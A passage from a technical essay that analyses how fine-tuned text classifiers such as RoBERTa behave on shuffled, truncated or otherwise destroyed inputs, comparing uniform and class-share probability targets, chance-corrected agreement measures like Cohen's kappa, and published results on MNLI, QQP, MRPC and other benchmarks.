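| Model C, if it ignores word order | 100% | same as for the intact text |
| Extra label "invalid" | 0% | close to 1 if it works well |

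A classifier that uses an extra label to reject ruined inputs misses both of Gupta and colleagues' targets even when it works perfectly. The useful measures for it are the share of ruined inputs it rejects and the share of valid inputs it keeps.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of methods for classifying plant diseases, presents the extra label as a strong but demanding option, because developers need to know what the unwanted inputs will look like and label examples of them. Adding a class also disturbs what a fine-tuned model has learned, so the researchers went back to the pre-trained weights. Training an existing classifier to give uniform outputs on unwanted images avoids this disruption. However, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that a classifier trained this way could still be arbitrarily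 confident about inputs far from its training data, and they recommend an explicit reject class.

### Uniform probabilities or class shares

Many classifiers have no reject label, so they can only show that an input is uninformative through the probabilities they assign. Gupta and colleagues want each of the N labels to get a probability of 1/N, but the answer is different under the standard theory of prediction.

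Suppose someone draws a pair of questions from QQP and asks for the probability that they are not duplicates, without showing either question. About 63% of QQP pairs are not duplicates. If the forecaster answers q, the expected log loss is

$$L(q) = -0.63\,\ln q \;-\; 0.37\,\ln(1-q)$$

The derivative is −0.63/q + 0.37/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.63. The expected loss there is 0.659. For the uniform answer, q = 0.5, it is 0.693, and for an overconfident q = 0.99 it is 1.710. With any number of labels, if the class shares are π₁ to π_N and the forecast is q₁ to q_N, the expected loss splits into two parts:

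$$-\sum_i \pi_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i \;+\; \sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{q_i}$$

The first part is the entropy of the class shares, which no forecast can change. The second part is never negative and is zero only if the forecast equals the class shares. For QQP, the second part is 0.034 when the forecast is uniform.

Gressmann and colleagues call a predictor "uninformed" if it gives the same output for every input. They prove that the best uninformed predictor under log loss outputs the class shares, and that no predictor can beat it if the inputs and labels are statistically independent. So if a transformation removes all information about the label of a QQP pair, the best response is always "not duplicate" with a confidence of 0.63. For MRPC, it is "paraphrase" with a confidence of 0.68. The choice of target hardly matters for SNLI, MNLI and SST-2, because their classes are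 nearly balanced.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, reach the same conclusion for image classifiers and call the uniform target an "unproven assumption". They use Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x') = \frac{P(x' \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x')} = P(y) \quad\text{if } x' \text{ and } y \text{ are independent}$$

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier trained on photographs with very unbalanced classes. An existing method identified foreign images by how close the classifier's output was to uniform, and they replaced the uniform distribution with the class shares. With the threshold set to accept 95% of valid images, the share of foreign images accepted fell from 80% to 70%. When they made the same correction to a method based on the largest probability, the share fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%, so that method still barely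 separated foreign images from valid ones.

Some classifiers' outputs approach the class shares without any special training. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measured the outputs of networks on increasingly unfamiliar inputs from eight datasets, including one of Amazon reviews. The less the inputs resembled the training data, the closer the outputs came to the best constant prediction, which under log loss is the class shares. The researchers' explanation is that the network's internal signals shrink on unfamiliar inputs, so constants learned in training dominate the output. They found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. RoBERTa's 0.97 on the alphabetical hypothesis is also far from the class shares, perhaps because a sorted sentence still consists of familiar words.

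Class shares also have the advantage of not depending on how finely the labels are divided. With SNLI's three labels, the uniform target gives entailment a probability of 1/3. If the other two labels are merged, as in RTE, it gives entailment 1/2, although the text and the evidence haven't changed. The class share of entailment is about a third in both cases.

### The defence of the uniform target

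The calculation for QQP assumes that there is a correct label to score the forecast against. The hidden pair of questions has one, which is "not duplicate" with a probability of 63%, but a destroyed pair may not. If f(x′) is undefined, the log loss for x′ is undefined too, and the proof that class shares minimise it doesn't apply. The class shares then predict the label of the original text, which the classifier never received. Equal probabilities mean that no label is more likely to be correct than any other, which is true if none of them applies.

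The theorem of Jiang and colleagues also describes only what a classifier should output if it has to choose among its classes. By their definition, a foreign image belongs to none of those classes, so its real chance of belonging to any of them is zero.

It is also unclear which class shares to use. Wang and colleagues note that the labels are distributed differently in QQP's test and training sets, and they describe inference as a task with "no natural input distribution". SNLI's classes are evenly split because of how the dataset was built, and there is no reason to expect the same split among sentence pairs in a real application. If the QQP shares were reversed, a forecast of 0.63 for "not duplicate" would have an expected loss of 0.797. The uniform forecast has a loss of 0.693 whatever the shares are, so it is the safest choice when they are unknown.

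The strongest practical argument for the uniform target concerns unbalanced tasks. Suppose 95% of the emails a company receives are wanted. A spam filter that follows the class shares would label a garbled email "wanted" with a probability of 0.95. If people check only predictions with a confidence below 0.9, nobody would look at that email, whereas a probability of 0.5 would send it for review. Since 0.5 is also the lowest confidence a classifier with two labels can have, a program can recognise it without information about the class shares.

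Training a classifier to predict a uniform distribution on uninformative inputs is harder when the classes are unbalanced. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes the uniform distribution as an ineffective target for such data and favours a separate class for out-of-distribution inputs.

### Which target fits which input

Class shares are a suitable answer when the input is damaged but the original still matters. If a file converter garbles some of a company's customer reviews, each original still had a sentiment, and the company may want the best guess at it. It can use the shares only if it knows them and the converter is equally likely to damage positive and negative reviews.

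When a forecast is based on class shares, whether to choose the most common label or abstain depends on the rewards. Kang and colleagues trained some of their models on a task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the most likely label has probability p, the expected reward for choosing it is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. A classifier that gives "not duplicate" a probability of 0.63 should therefore abstain. If the reward for a wrong label were −1, the expected reward would be 2p − 1 = 0.26, so the classifier should guess.

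Uniform probabilities suit an input that never had a label, such as a row of punctuation or a recipe submitted as a film review, if the classifier cannot reject it. If the classifier has a reject label and the developers can collect realistic examples of bad input, rejection is clearer.

Neither target suits an input that still carries some evidence. The best prediction is then P(y | x′), the probability of each label given the remaining evidence, which should favour "positive" for the shuffled review containing "thrilling". Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that training an image classifier towards uniform probabilities erases useful resemblances. For example, a classifier that knows only cats, dogs and trucks has no correct label for a school bus, but the bus looks more like a truck than a cat. They instead trained the classifier on a softened version of its own probabilities.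 On one large collection of photographs, this reduced the rate of wrongly accepted images from outside its known classes by only about 2% compared with uniform targets.

Whatever the target output is, it should apply only to inputs that are really ruined. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained an image classifier to give uniform outputs on foreign pictures, then tested it on valid pictures that looked unlike its training data. Its accuracy was more than 10% lower than an ordinarily trained classifier's. In text, the equivalent of these valid but unfamiliar pictures might be the untidy telephone transcripts in MNLI.

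A company that only wants to filter out bad inputs just needs the classifier to be less confident on them than on valid inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that classifiers tend to assign lower probabilities to foreign inputs than to inputs they classify correctly, even when both are high. If every valid digit got at least 0.99 and every noise image got 0.91, a threshold of 0.95 would separate them perfectly, although 0.91 is far above both 1/N and any plausible class share.

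## What agreement and confidence would chance alone produce?

The tables in Gupta and colleagues' paper include a "Random" row, which gives 33.3% for datasets with three labels and 50% for those with two. These values, 1/N for N labels, are the targets for both agreement and confidence. The agreement target is right for only some datasets. For confidence, 1/N is the lowest value any classifier can reach, and truly random outputs would average well above it.

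### Deriving chance agreement

Suppose a classifier's predictions on the transformed inputs are unrelated to its predictions on the originals. Then the predicted label of an original would match that of a transformed example drawn at random from the whole dataset just as often as it would match that of its own transformed version.

Let p_k be the share of originals that the classifier labels k, and q_k the share of transformed inputs that it labels k. In a random pairing, both labels are k with probability p_k q_k. Chance agreement is the sum over all the labels:

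$$A_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k\, q_k$$

In the invented example with five inference pairs, the classifier labelled two pairs as entailment, one as neutral and two as contradiction before the transformation. Afterwards it labelled two as entailment, two as neutral and one as contradiction. Chance agreement is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32, while the observed agreement was 0.60.

The formula can also be written as

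$$A_0 = \frac{1}{N} + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(p_k - \frac{1}{N}\right)\left(q_k - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

If either set of shares is uniform, every term in the sum is zero and chance agreement is 1/N. With two labels, this is the only way to get 1/N. With three or more, nonzero terms can also cancel out. Chance agreement is above 1/N when both sets of shares are weighted towards the same labels, and below it when they are weighted towards different ones.

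If the classifier gives every transformed input the same label k, then q_k is 1 and chance agreement is p_k. Observed agreement is also p_k, because the only predictions that stay the same are those that were already k.

### Three chance levels for one dataset

For example, in MRPC, the set of sentence pairs from online news, 279 of the 408 validation pairs (68.4%) are paraphrases. If the classifier labels the same share of the original pairs as paraphrases, chance agreement depends on how it labels the transformed pairs. The last two columns show how many points the reported agreement lies above or below each chance level.

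| Labels on the transformed pairs | Chance agreement | Shuffle (80.4%) | Replace (56.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half "paraphrase", half "not a paraphrase" | 50.0% | +30.4 | +6.6 |
| Same shares as the originals | 56.8% | +23.6 | −0.2 |
| All "paraphrase" | 68.4% | +12.0 | −11.8 |

Agreement under Shuffle is far above chance in every row. Agreement under Replace is above chance if we assume even guessing, but it almost exactly matches the value for unchanged shares. The last row can't be what happened in either case, since agreement would then have been exactly 68.4%, but it shows how high agreement can be without the classifier using the transformed text.

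These figures use the dataset's class shares because Gupta and colleagues did not publish the shares of their classifier's predictions. The substitute is probably a good one for MRPC. Pham and colleagues' own RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled 255 of the 279 paraphrases and 101 of the 129 other pairs, so it answered "paraphrase" for 283 of the 408 pairs (69.4%), when 279 were paraphrases. But the substitute can fail, as it does on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. By similar arithmetic, their RoBERTa classifier called 80% of the sentences acceptable, when only 70% were.

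The shares after the transformation are harder to guess, but the agreement score limits them. Shuffle changed 19.6% of the labels, so the share of "paraphrase" can have moved by at most 19.6 points, to between 48.8% and 88.0%. Chance agreement must then lie between 49.6% and 64.0%, well below the reported 80.4%. Replace changed 43.4% of the labels, so the share of "paraphrase" could be from 25% to 88%, and chance agreement from 41% to 64%. The reported 56.6% falls inside this range, so we can't tell from it whether the predictions under Replace kept any connection with the originals.

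For QQP, the three chance levels are 50%, 53.5% and 63.2%, the last for a classifier that always answers "not duplicate". SNLI, MNLI and SST-2 have nearly balanced classes, so the chance level is close to 1/N however the classifier labels the transformed inputs.

Chance agreement is not a useful baseline for CopySort and CopyOne, because Gupta and colleagues score them against a default label. When every "original" label is the same, the formula for chance agreement gives the observed score, so any score is exactly at chance. The 50% in the "Random" row is instead the expected score of a classifier that guesses evenly between the labels.

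### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is hard to compare across datasets because chance contributes a different amount to each. Researchers who measure how well human annotators agree have the same problem, and they correct for it with

$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

where A is the observed agreement. As Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain, the numerator is the agreement found beyond chance and the denominator is the most that anyone could have found. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything lower.

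Correcting for chance can change how datasets rank. Under Sort, agreement is 79.1% on MNLI and 81.1% on MRPC. Assuming the label shares stay the same, the corrected values are 0.69 for MNLI and 0.56 for MRPC, because chance agreement is lower with MNLI's three balanced labels than with MRPC's two unbalanced ones.

Three well-known coefficients use this formula and differ only in how they calculate A₀. Bennett's S is based on the assumption that every label is equally likely, so A₀ is always 1/N. The "Random" row of Gupta and colleagues is based on the same assumption. Scott's π (pi) uses one set of shares, calculated from the two lists of labels combined. Cohen's κ (kappa) uses a separate set of shares for each list, as in the derivation above.

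| Coefficient | The five invented pairs | MRPC, if every transformed pair gets "paraphrase" |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| π | 0.39 | −0.19 |
| κ | 0.41 | 0.00 |

The coefficients are nearly equal on the invented pairs, but they differ widely when the classifier gives a constant answer. In that case, its labels after the transformation give no information about its labels before, so the correct score is zero, and only κ gives it. S counts the shared preference for "paraphrase" as real agreement. π is negative because it assumes that both lists come from the same distribution and so counts the shift towards "paraphrase" as disagreement.

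Artstein and Poesio prefer π-style coefficients for testing annotation guidelines, because the annotators are interchangeable and any systematic difference between them is a fault. The two lists of labels here are not interchangeable, because one comes from valid text and the other from damaged text, and there is no reason to expect each label to make up the same share of both.

S is also flawed because a developer can raise it by adding a label that the classifier never uses. The 56.6% for Replace gives an S of 0.13 with two labels but 0.35 with a third, unused label, even though the predictions are the same.

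Researchers have already used κ to compare one model's predictions before and after a change. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, applied it to language models that answered the same inference questions under differently worded or constructed prompts. They also checked that the models weren't giving one label throughout. This was sensible because if a model gives the same label to everything both before and after the change, A and A₀ are both 1 and κ is zero divided by zero.

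Weber and colleagues wanted κ to be close to 1, because changing the prompt should not change the answer. Annotation researchers also want a κ close to 1, and Artstein and Poesio cite Cohen's remark that merely beating chance is trivial. For a truly destroyed input, however, the target is 0, and a κ reliably above 0 is the finding of interest.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a helpful interpretation. Imagine that the classifier copies its original prediction for a share c of the transformed inputs, and for the rest draws a label at random from the same class shares. The copied labels always agree and the others agree at the chance rate, so

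$$A = c + (1 - c)\,A_0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0} = \kappa$$

If the label shares stay the same, κ for Shuffle on MRPC is 0.55, as if the classifier had copied 55% of its predictions and drawn the rest blindly. Across all the shares that the published agreement allows, κ is between 0.46 and 0.61. If the blind labels are drawn with different shares, κ can differ somewhat from c, the fraction copied. For example, if the classifier copies half of its MRPC predictions and answers "paraphrase" for the rest, agreement is 84.2% and κ is 0.58, while c is 0.50. Klein and colleagues prove that κ equals c when the original predictions are spread evenly over the labels.

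### When one label is much more common

κ has a reputation for behaving strangely on unbalanced data. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, includes a striking case. Two raters each chose "agree" for 95.0% of the pairs they checked, and their answers matched 90.4% of the time. But chance agreement was 90.5%, so κ was −0.011. The researchers describe this as a paradox and also report a coefficient with a fixed chance level of 50%, which gives 0.808, and another called Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.894.

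Those two higher numbers are weak evidence that the raters' answers were related. Two people who each ticked "agree" on a random 95% of items would be expected to score 0.81 and 0.895. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that both coefficients can be positive even when labels are drawn independently from the same skewed distribution. They note that the chance level always depends on the chosen model of chance, and advise researchers to choose the model in advance, report the raw agreement and the class shares, and try at least one alternative model.

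κ gives the right answer here. If a spam filter labels 95% of ordinary emails "wanted" and 95% of their garbled versions "wanted", with no connection between the two labels, its agreement would be 90.5%. A reader who compared this with the 50% target would conclude that the filter can recognize the emails despite the garbling. κ would be 0, because chance alone produces that much agreement.

But when one of two labels is rare, κ depends on very few examples. Artstein and Poesio show that κ then roughly equals the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. In a set of 408 emails with 5% spam, only about 20 emails would be labelled spam, so a handful of changed predictions could change κ a lot.

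Pham and colleagues avoid the problem with their balanced sets of correctly labelled examples. The original predictions in these sets are split exactly evenly between the labels, so chance agreement is 50% no matter how the classifier labels the shuffled inputs. They convert the result into a Word-Order Sensitivity score,

$$s = \frac{100 - A}{100 - b}$$

where A is the percentage of predictions that survive shuffling and b is the chance level, here 50. This is one minus the corrected agreement. On MRPC, an average of 83.9% of predictions survived, so the score is 0.32 and the corrected agreement is 0.68.

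That is higher than the 0.55 from Gupta and colleagues' data, but the two experiments differ in more than the correction. Gupta and colleagues used a stricter shuffling rule. Pham and colleagues also excluded every pair that the classifier got wrong, and its predictions were probably least stable on those pairs. The balanced MRPC set for RoBERTa contains only 202 of the 408 pairs.

### Sampling error

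An agreement score from a limited number of examples would vary if someone drew a new sample. The usual estimate of this variation, the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

For MRPC, n is 408, so with agreement near 50% or 57%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval extends almost 5 points either way. For Replace, the interval is roughly 52% to 61%, which excludes 50% but has 56.8% well within it. Whether the result is statistically significant therefore depends on which chance level is used. QQP has about 40,000 validation pairs and a standard error of only a quarter of a point, so the uncertainty about the chance level is much larger than the sampling error in its published agreement scores.

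Gupta and colleagues averaged their Shuffle results over five random seeds. Averaging reduces the variation caused by random word order, but not the variation caused by the choice of pairs, because every seed used the same 408 pairs. It also doesn't show how much the result would change if they fine-tuned the classifier again.

The simple formula is also incomplete for corrected scores, because the researchers estimate A₀ from the same predictions as A. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, ran into this problem when they compared the errors of image classifiers with those of people. They simulated 100,000 experiments with two independent decision makers and found that the commonly reported interval did not match the simulated one. Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping instead. Applied to agreement, the procedure would be:

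1. Draw n examples at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, and keep each original prediction together with its transformed one.
2. Calculate κ for this new sample.
3. Repeat many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In their simulations, the interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, almost exactly the size of MRPC. A difference of 0.05 in κ between two classifiers on that dataset would therefore be weak evidence that one handles damaged text better. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, likewise warns that reporting a single figure without an interval overstates its precision.

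A small dataset is especially risky when the target is chance-level agreement, because an unreliable classifier can appear successful if its score does not differ significantly from chance. With a sample of 100 pairs, many unreliable classifiers would meet that standard.

### Confidence has a floor

Agreement can be above or below its chance level, but confidence can't be lower than 1/N, the value for a uniform output. Confidence equals 1/N only if every output in the dataset is exactly uniform.

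Small fluctuations in either direction raise average confidence, because confidence is the probability of whichever label is predicted. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the positive label a probability of 0.45 for half of the transformed inputs and 0.55 for the rest. The positive label averages 0.50, so there is no overall preference. But the predicted label always has a probability of 0.55, so average confidence is 0.55.

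Outputs that were literally random would be much further from the floor. With two labels, let the probability of the positive label be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The larger of the two probabilities then lies anywhere between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75. For N labels, if every possible set of probabilities is equally likely, the average of the largest is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

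This is the expected length of the longest piece when someone breaks a stick of length 1 at N − 1 random points. It is 0.61 for three labels and 0.29 for ten, nearly three times the floor of 0.10.

These numbers are useful for comparison, but there is no single chance level of confidence. Once we know the class shares, independence determines the expected agreement, but not how far apart a classifier's scores lie. Doubling all the scores of the two-label classifier that averages 0.75 leaves every predicted label the same, so agreement doesn't change, but average confidence rises to 0.85. Larger multiples can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. A classifier's labels could therefore be unrelated to the originals and still each have a confidence of 0.99.

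For MRPC, the reference value for confidence is 0.50 if every output is uniform, 0.68 if the classifier always returns the class shares, and 0.75 if its outputs are evenly spread. RoBERTa's confidence on the Shuffle and Replace inputs was about 0.98, far above all three, so the choice of reference value doesn't affect this result. It would matter for a classifier with a confidence of 0.65, which is above the uniform value but slightly lower than the class shares would justify.

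### Ties at the target

The two targets of Gupta and colleagues interfere with each other, because when the outputs are exactly uniform, the software's tie-breaking rule determines the predicted label. If the software always returns the first label, agreement on MRPC is 68.4% when "paraphrase" comes first and 31.6% when "not a paraphrase" does. If it breaks ties at random, agreement is about 50%, even though the classifier's probabilities are identical in all three cases. κ avoids this problem because it is exactly 0 when the software always returns the same label and close to 0 when it breaks ties at random.

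When two labels are nearly tied, models with almost the same outputs can also predict different labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model that assigns two labels probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another that assigns them 0.51 and 0.49. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate agreement from the full probabilities. They multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and add up the products, which gives the chance that two labels drawn at random, one from each model's output, would match.

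When this measure is applied to one classifier before and after a transformation, it equals exactly 1/N whenever the transformed output is uniform, regardless of the original output or how the software breaks ties. However, it mixes agreement with confidence. If the output is 0.51 and 0.49 both before and after, the predicted labels agree 100% of the time, yet the measure gives 0.5002, barely above the value for unrelated predictions.

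### The four combinations

Agreement and confidence can each be high or low independently of the other, so a classifier can respond to transformed inputs in four ways. "High" agreement here means clearly above chance, and "high" confidence means well above 1/N.

| Agreement | Confidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | MRPC under Shuffle: 80.4% and 0.98 |
| High | Low | Outputs of 0.51 for the original label every time |
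| Low | High | MRPC under Replace: 56.6% and 0.98; CoLA after shuffling: 50.7% and 0.95 |
| Low | Low | Uniform outputs |

When agreement and confidence are both high, the classifier is using something the transformation left in place. This is a fault if the remaining text no longer supports the label.

High agreement with low confidence is less alarming in practice. The classifier still detects traces of the original label, but users can see from its low probabilities that they shouldn't rely on its predictions, and a company that reviews every prediction below 0.9 would catch all of them. None of the tasks Pham and colleagues tested shows this pattern clearly. The closest is RTE, an inference task on which 75.7% of predictions stayed the same after shuffling, with an average confidence of 0.80. But confidence on the intact sentences was only 0.81, so shuffling hardly reduced it.

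When both are low, the classifier meets both of Gupta and colleagues' targets, and a program can easily pick out the affected inputs.

Low agreement with high confidence is the hardest combination to interpret. On CoLA it was the right response, because "unacceptable" is nearly always the correct label for a shuffled sentence. Each original label had the same number of sentences, so the agreement of 50.69% is the average of the percentage of predictions that stayed the same for each label. A classifier that called every shuffled sentence unacceptable would keep all of its "unacceptable" predictions and none of its "acceptable" ones, for an agreement of 50%. The real classifiers came close to this.

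For example, a RoBERTa classifier labeled "Medea denied poisoning the phoenix" acceptable with a probability of 0.99 and the shuffled version "Medea phoenix poisoning the denied" unacceptable with a probability of 0.96. It labeled another shuffled version, "poisoning the phoenix denied Medea", acceptable with a probability of 0.53, but that one is just about readable as a sentence. Agreement also rose to 56.4% when the researchers shuffled blocks of three words, which keeps more of the grammar intact.

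The agreement figure depends heavily on the balancing. Before Pham and colleagues balanced the set, RoBERTa labelled about 20% of the CoLA sentences unacceptable. If it had then rejected every shuffled sentence, agreement would have been about 20% on that unbalanced set, compared with 50% on the balanced one.

Replace on MRPC also combines chance-level agreement with high confidence, but the result is harder to judge. When half of one sentence consists of random tokens, "not a paraphrase" is a defensible answer and "paraphrase" is not. The published agreement is compatible with a classifier that gave the defensible answer for 75% of the pairs and with one that gave it for only 12%. Researchers would need to publish the share of transformed inputs that received each label to distinguish these cases.

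## What did the first classifiers tested show?

In 2020 and 2021, three teams separately gave damaged text to fine-tuned classifiers. Gupta and colleagues damaged the text in the most ways, Pham and colleagues covered the most tasks, and Sinha and colleagues made the largest number of scrambled versions of each example. In most of these experiments, more than two thirds of the labels stayed the same and the classifiers remained confident.

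### Agreement for each transformation

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each dataset for three epochs (passes through the training data), using settings the model's developers suggested. The table shows the percentage agreement on the validation examples. It omits CopySort and CopyOne because their scores use a default label. MRPC has no PBSMT figure because its training set is too small for the translation system.

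| Dataset | Sort | Reverse | Shuffle | Drop | Repeat | Replace | PBSMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 79.1 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 69.4 | 49.7 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| SNLI | 82.6 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 72.7 | 68.5 | 51.9 | 65.6 |
| QQP | 88.3 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 80.4 | 77.1 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| MRPC | 81.1 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 76.7 | 68.1 | 56.6 | – |
| SST-2 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 78.1 | 75.2 |

Reordering the words changed at most a quarter of the labels on any dataset. Shuffle breaks up every pair of neighbouring words and Sort leaves some intact, but agreement was almost the same for both, so intact pairs can't explain much of the agreement. Reverse had the lowest agreement of the three on all five datasets, perhaps because it tends to swap subject and object. Average agreement on reordered text was 83.5% for SST-2 and 78.5% for MNLI, but the two were almost equal after correcting for chance,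 at 0.67 and 0.68.

Drop, Repeat and Replace all remove the half of the tokens with the lowest importance scores. If those scores were accurate, deleting these tokens would rarely change the label. Deleting them changed 31% of the labels on MNLI, so many of the low-scoring tokens evidently mattered.

Agreement also depended on which tokens filled the gaps. Filling the gaps with copies of the most important tokens lowered agreement on MNLI from 69.4% to 49.7%. Random tokens lowered it on every dataset, by 21 points on SNLI. Random words in a hypothesis introduce things that the premise doesn't mention, so a classifier that switches from "entailment" to "neutral" is responding sensibly.

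For sentiment classification, agreement stayed between 75% and 85% regardless of the type of damage. Deleting half of each review changed as many labels as reversing it.

PBSMT generates a new hypothesis from phrases typical of the original pair's label, so a classifier that relies on such phrases should still predict that label. On the inference datasets, the classifiers kept the label much more often for entailment and contradiction than for neutral. Gupta and colleagues conclude from the higher score on SNLI that its classifier depends more on these phrases than the MNLI classifier does. They also suggest that SNLI classifiers may be more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, but the evidence is mixed, since agreement under Replace was 11 points lower on SNLI than on MNLI.

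In one QQP pair, both questions ask how to find out which operating system the writer has, and one specifies a Macbook. Repeat turned the question that doesn't mention a Macbook into "out out i find out what out out i find?", which no longer mentions an operating system. RoBERTa still labelled the pair a duplicate, and the probability it gave that label rose from 0.9953 to 0.9998.

### Pairs made from copied text

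Gupta and colleagues chose "entailment" as the default label for inference and "paraphrase" for paraphrase detection, because earlier research found that inference models tend to predict entailment when the two texts share words. The table gives the percentage of pairs that received the default label.

| Transformation | MNLI | SNLI | QQP | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopySort | 90.5 | 81.3 | 93.5 | 96.8 |
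| CopyOne | 80.4 | 83.7 | 98.9 | 100 |

The CopySort scores are hard to interpret. The second text is a scrambled copy of the first, and every sentence entails and paraphrases itself, so a classifier that could unscramble the copy would give the default label. A classifier that only counted shared words would give the same label.

The CopyOne scores on paraphrase detection are harder to justify. One transformed pair consisted of "How do I post a question in quora?" and the fragment "ora", and RoBERTa labelled them duplicates with a probability of 0.9998. It gave the same label to 98.9% of the QQP pairs. Only about 37% of the original pairs are duplicates, so the classifier wasn't just defaulting to the most common label.

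Gupta and colleagues include these scores in their published averages, which raises them. Their average for reordered text on MNLI is 82.4%, but Sort, Reverse and Shuffle alone average 78.5%. Their average for the gradient-based transformations is 65.6%, which falls to 60.7% without CopyOne.

### Confidence on valid and damaged text

The last column of this table averages confidence over all the transformations, including the two that copy text. All figures are percentages.

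| Dataset | Accuracy, valid text | Confidence, valid text | Confidence, transformed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31 | 98.27 | 94.63 |
| SNLI | 90.87 | 98.38 | 92.46 |
| QQP | 90.70 | 98.89 | 98.78 |
| MRPC | 89.46 | 98.40 | 97.77 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 99.75 | 99.13 |

On every dataset, the classifier's confidence on damaged text was higher than its accuracy on valid text. On MNLI, damaging the text raised the probability of the two labels the classifier didn't choose from 1.7% to 5.4%, but a uniform output would have given them 66.7%. The lowest average confidence for any single transformation was 89.15%, on reversed SNLI hypotheses.

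Confidence stayed high even when many labels changed. Repeat changed half of the MNLI labels, but the classifier still gave its predictions an average probability of 90.5%. A user who looked only at the probabilities would have had little warning that the labels had changed.

On QQP, Replace raised confidence to 99.56%, higher than for valid questions. Some of that confidence may be justified, since "not duplicate" is a reasonable label for a question full of random words. That reason doesn't apply to SST-2, where average confidence was above 99% even though neither label suits a meaningless string.

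### Eleven models on MNLI

Gupta and colleagues repeated the agreement test on MNLI with ten more models. In the table, "word order" includes CopySort and "gradient" includes CopyOne.

| Model | Pre-training task | Word order | Gradient | PBSMT | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Masked words, next sentence | 80.5 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 67.1 |
| BERT-large | Masked words, next sentence | 81.0 | 59.9 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
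| RoBERTa-base | Masked words | 82.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 71.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked words | 82.9 | 68.2 | 57.4 | 73.5 |
| ALBERT-base | Masked words, order of sentences | 78.6 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 67.6 |
| SpanBERT-base | Masked spans, next sentence | 81.0 | 57.1 | 55.4 | 67.6 |
| BART-base | Masked words and spans, shuffled sentences | 78.7 | 64.8 | 56.5 | 70.0 |
| ELECTRA-base | Detecting replaced tokens | 79.4 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 68.8 |
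| XLNet-base | Predicting words in varying orders | 81.3 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 70.1 |
| ESIM with ELMo | Predicting the next word | 76.5 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 75.8 |
| ESIM with GloVe | None | 74.2 | 75.3 | 63.4 | 73.5 |

The overall averages range from 67.1% to 75.8%. Small gaps between models mean little because some of the published figures are inconsistent. BERT-base's gradient average is 57.0% in one table and 59.4% in another, and ALBERT's overall average is either 67.6% or 66.6%. Gupta and colleagues also don't report how much the scores vary when they fine-tune the same model again.

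Larger models did no better. The paper gives BERT's and RoBERTa's scores for each transformation separately, so we can recalculate their averages without the copied texts. The new averages are 64.0% for BERT-base, 65.9% for BERT-large, 67.8% for RoBERTa-base and 68.8% for RoBERTa-large. Most of the original gap between the two RoBERTa models came from CopyOne, where the larger model chose "entailment" for 89.8% of pairs and the smaller one for 80.4%.

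The pre-training task made little difference either. ELECTRA is pre-trained to detect which tokens in a text have been replaced, which is close to the skill needed for these tests, yet its average is in the middle of the range. Fine-tuning on MNLI does not encourage this skill, since none of the training examples contain deliberately damaged text.

Unlike the other nine models, the two ESIM models are recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another, so Gupta and colleagues thought they might be more sensitive to word order. They were slightly more sensitive, with agreement of 74.2% and 76.5% on reordered text, compared with 78.6% to 82.9% for the other models. The ESIM models still have two of the highest overall averages because they kept far more labels when tokens were missing or replaced. Part of that difference may come from the inputs, since each model's own gradients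 determine which tokens it loses.

### Shuffled sentences in five two-label tasks

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on six two-label tasks from GLUE. They shuffled the words of one sentence in each example ten times and averaged the results across the three models. Their sets of correctly labelled examples were balanced between the two labels, so chance agreement is 50%. The table leaves out CoLA, where rejecting shuffled sentences is the right response. QNLI asks whether a passage answers a question.

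| Task | Labels kept after shuffling | Labels kept after swapping two nouns | Confidence, intact | Confidence, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.7% | 85.9% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
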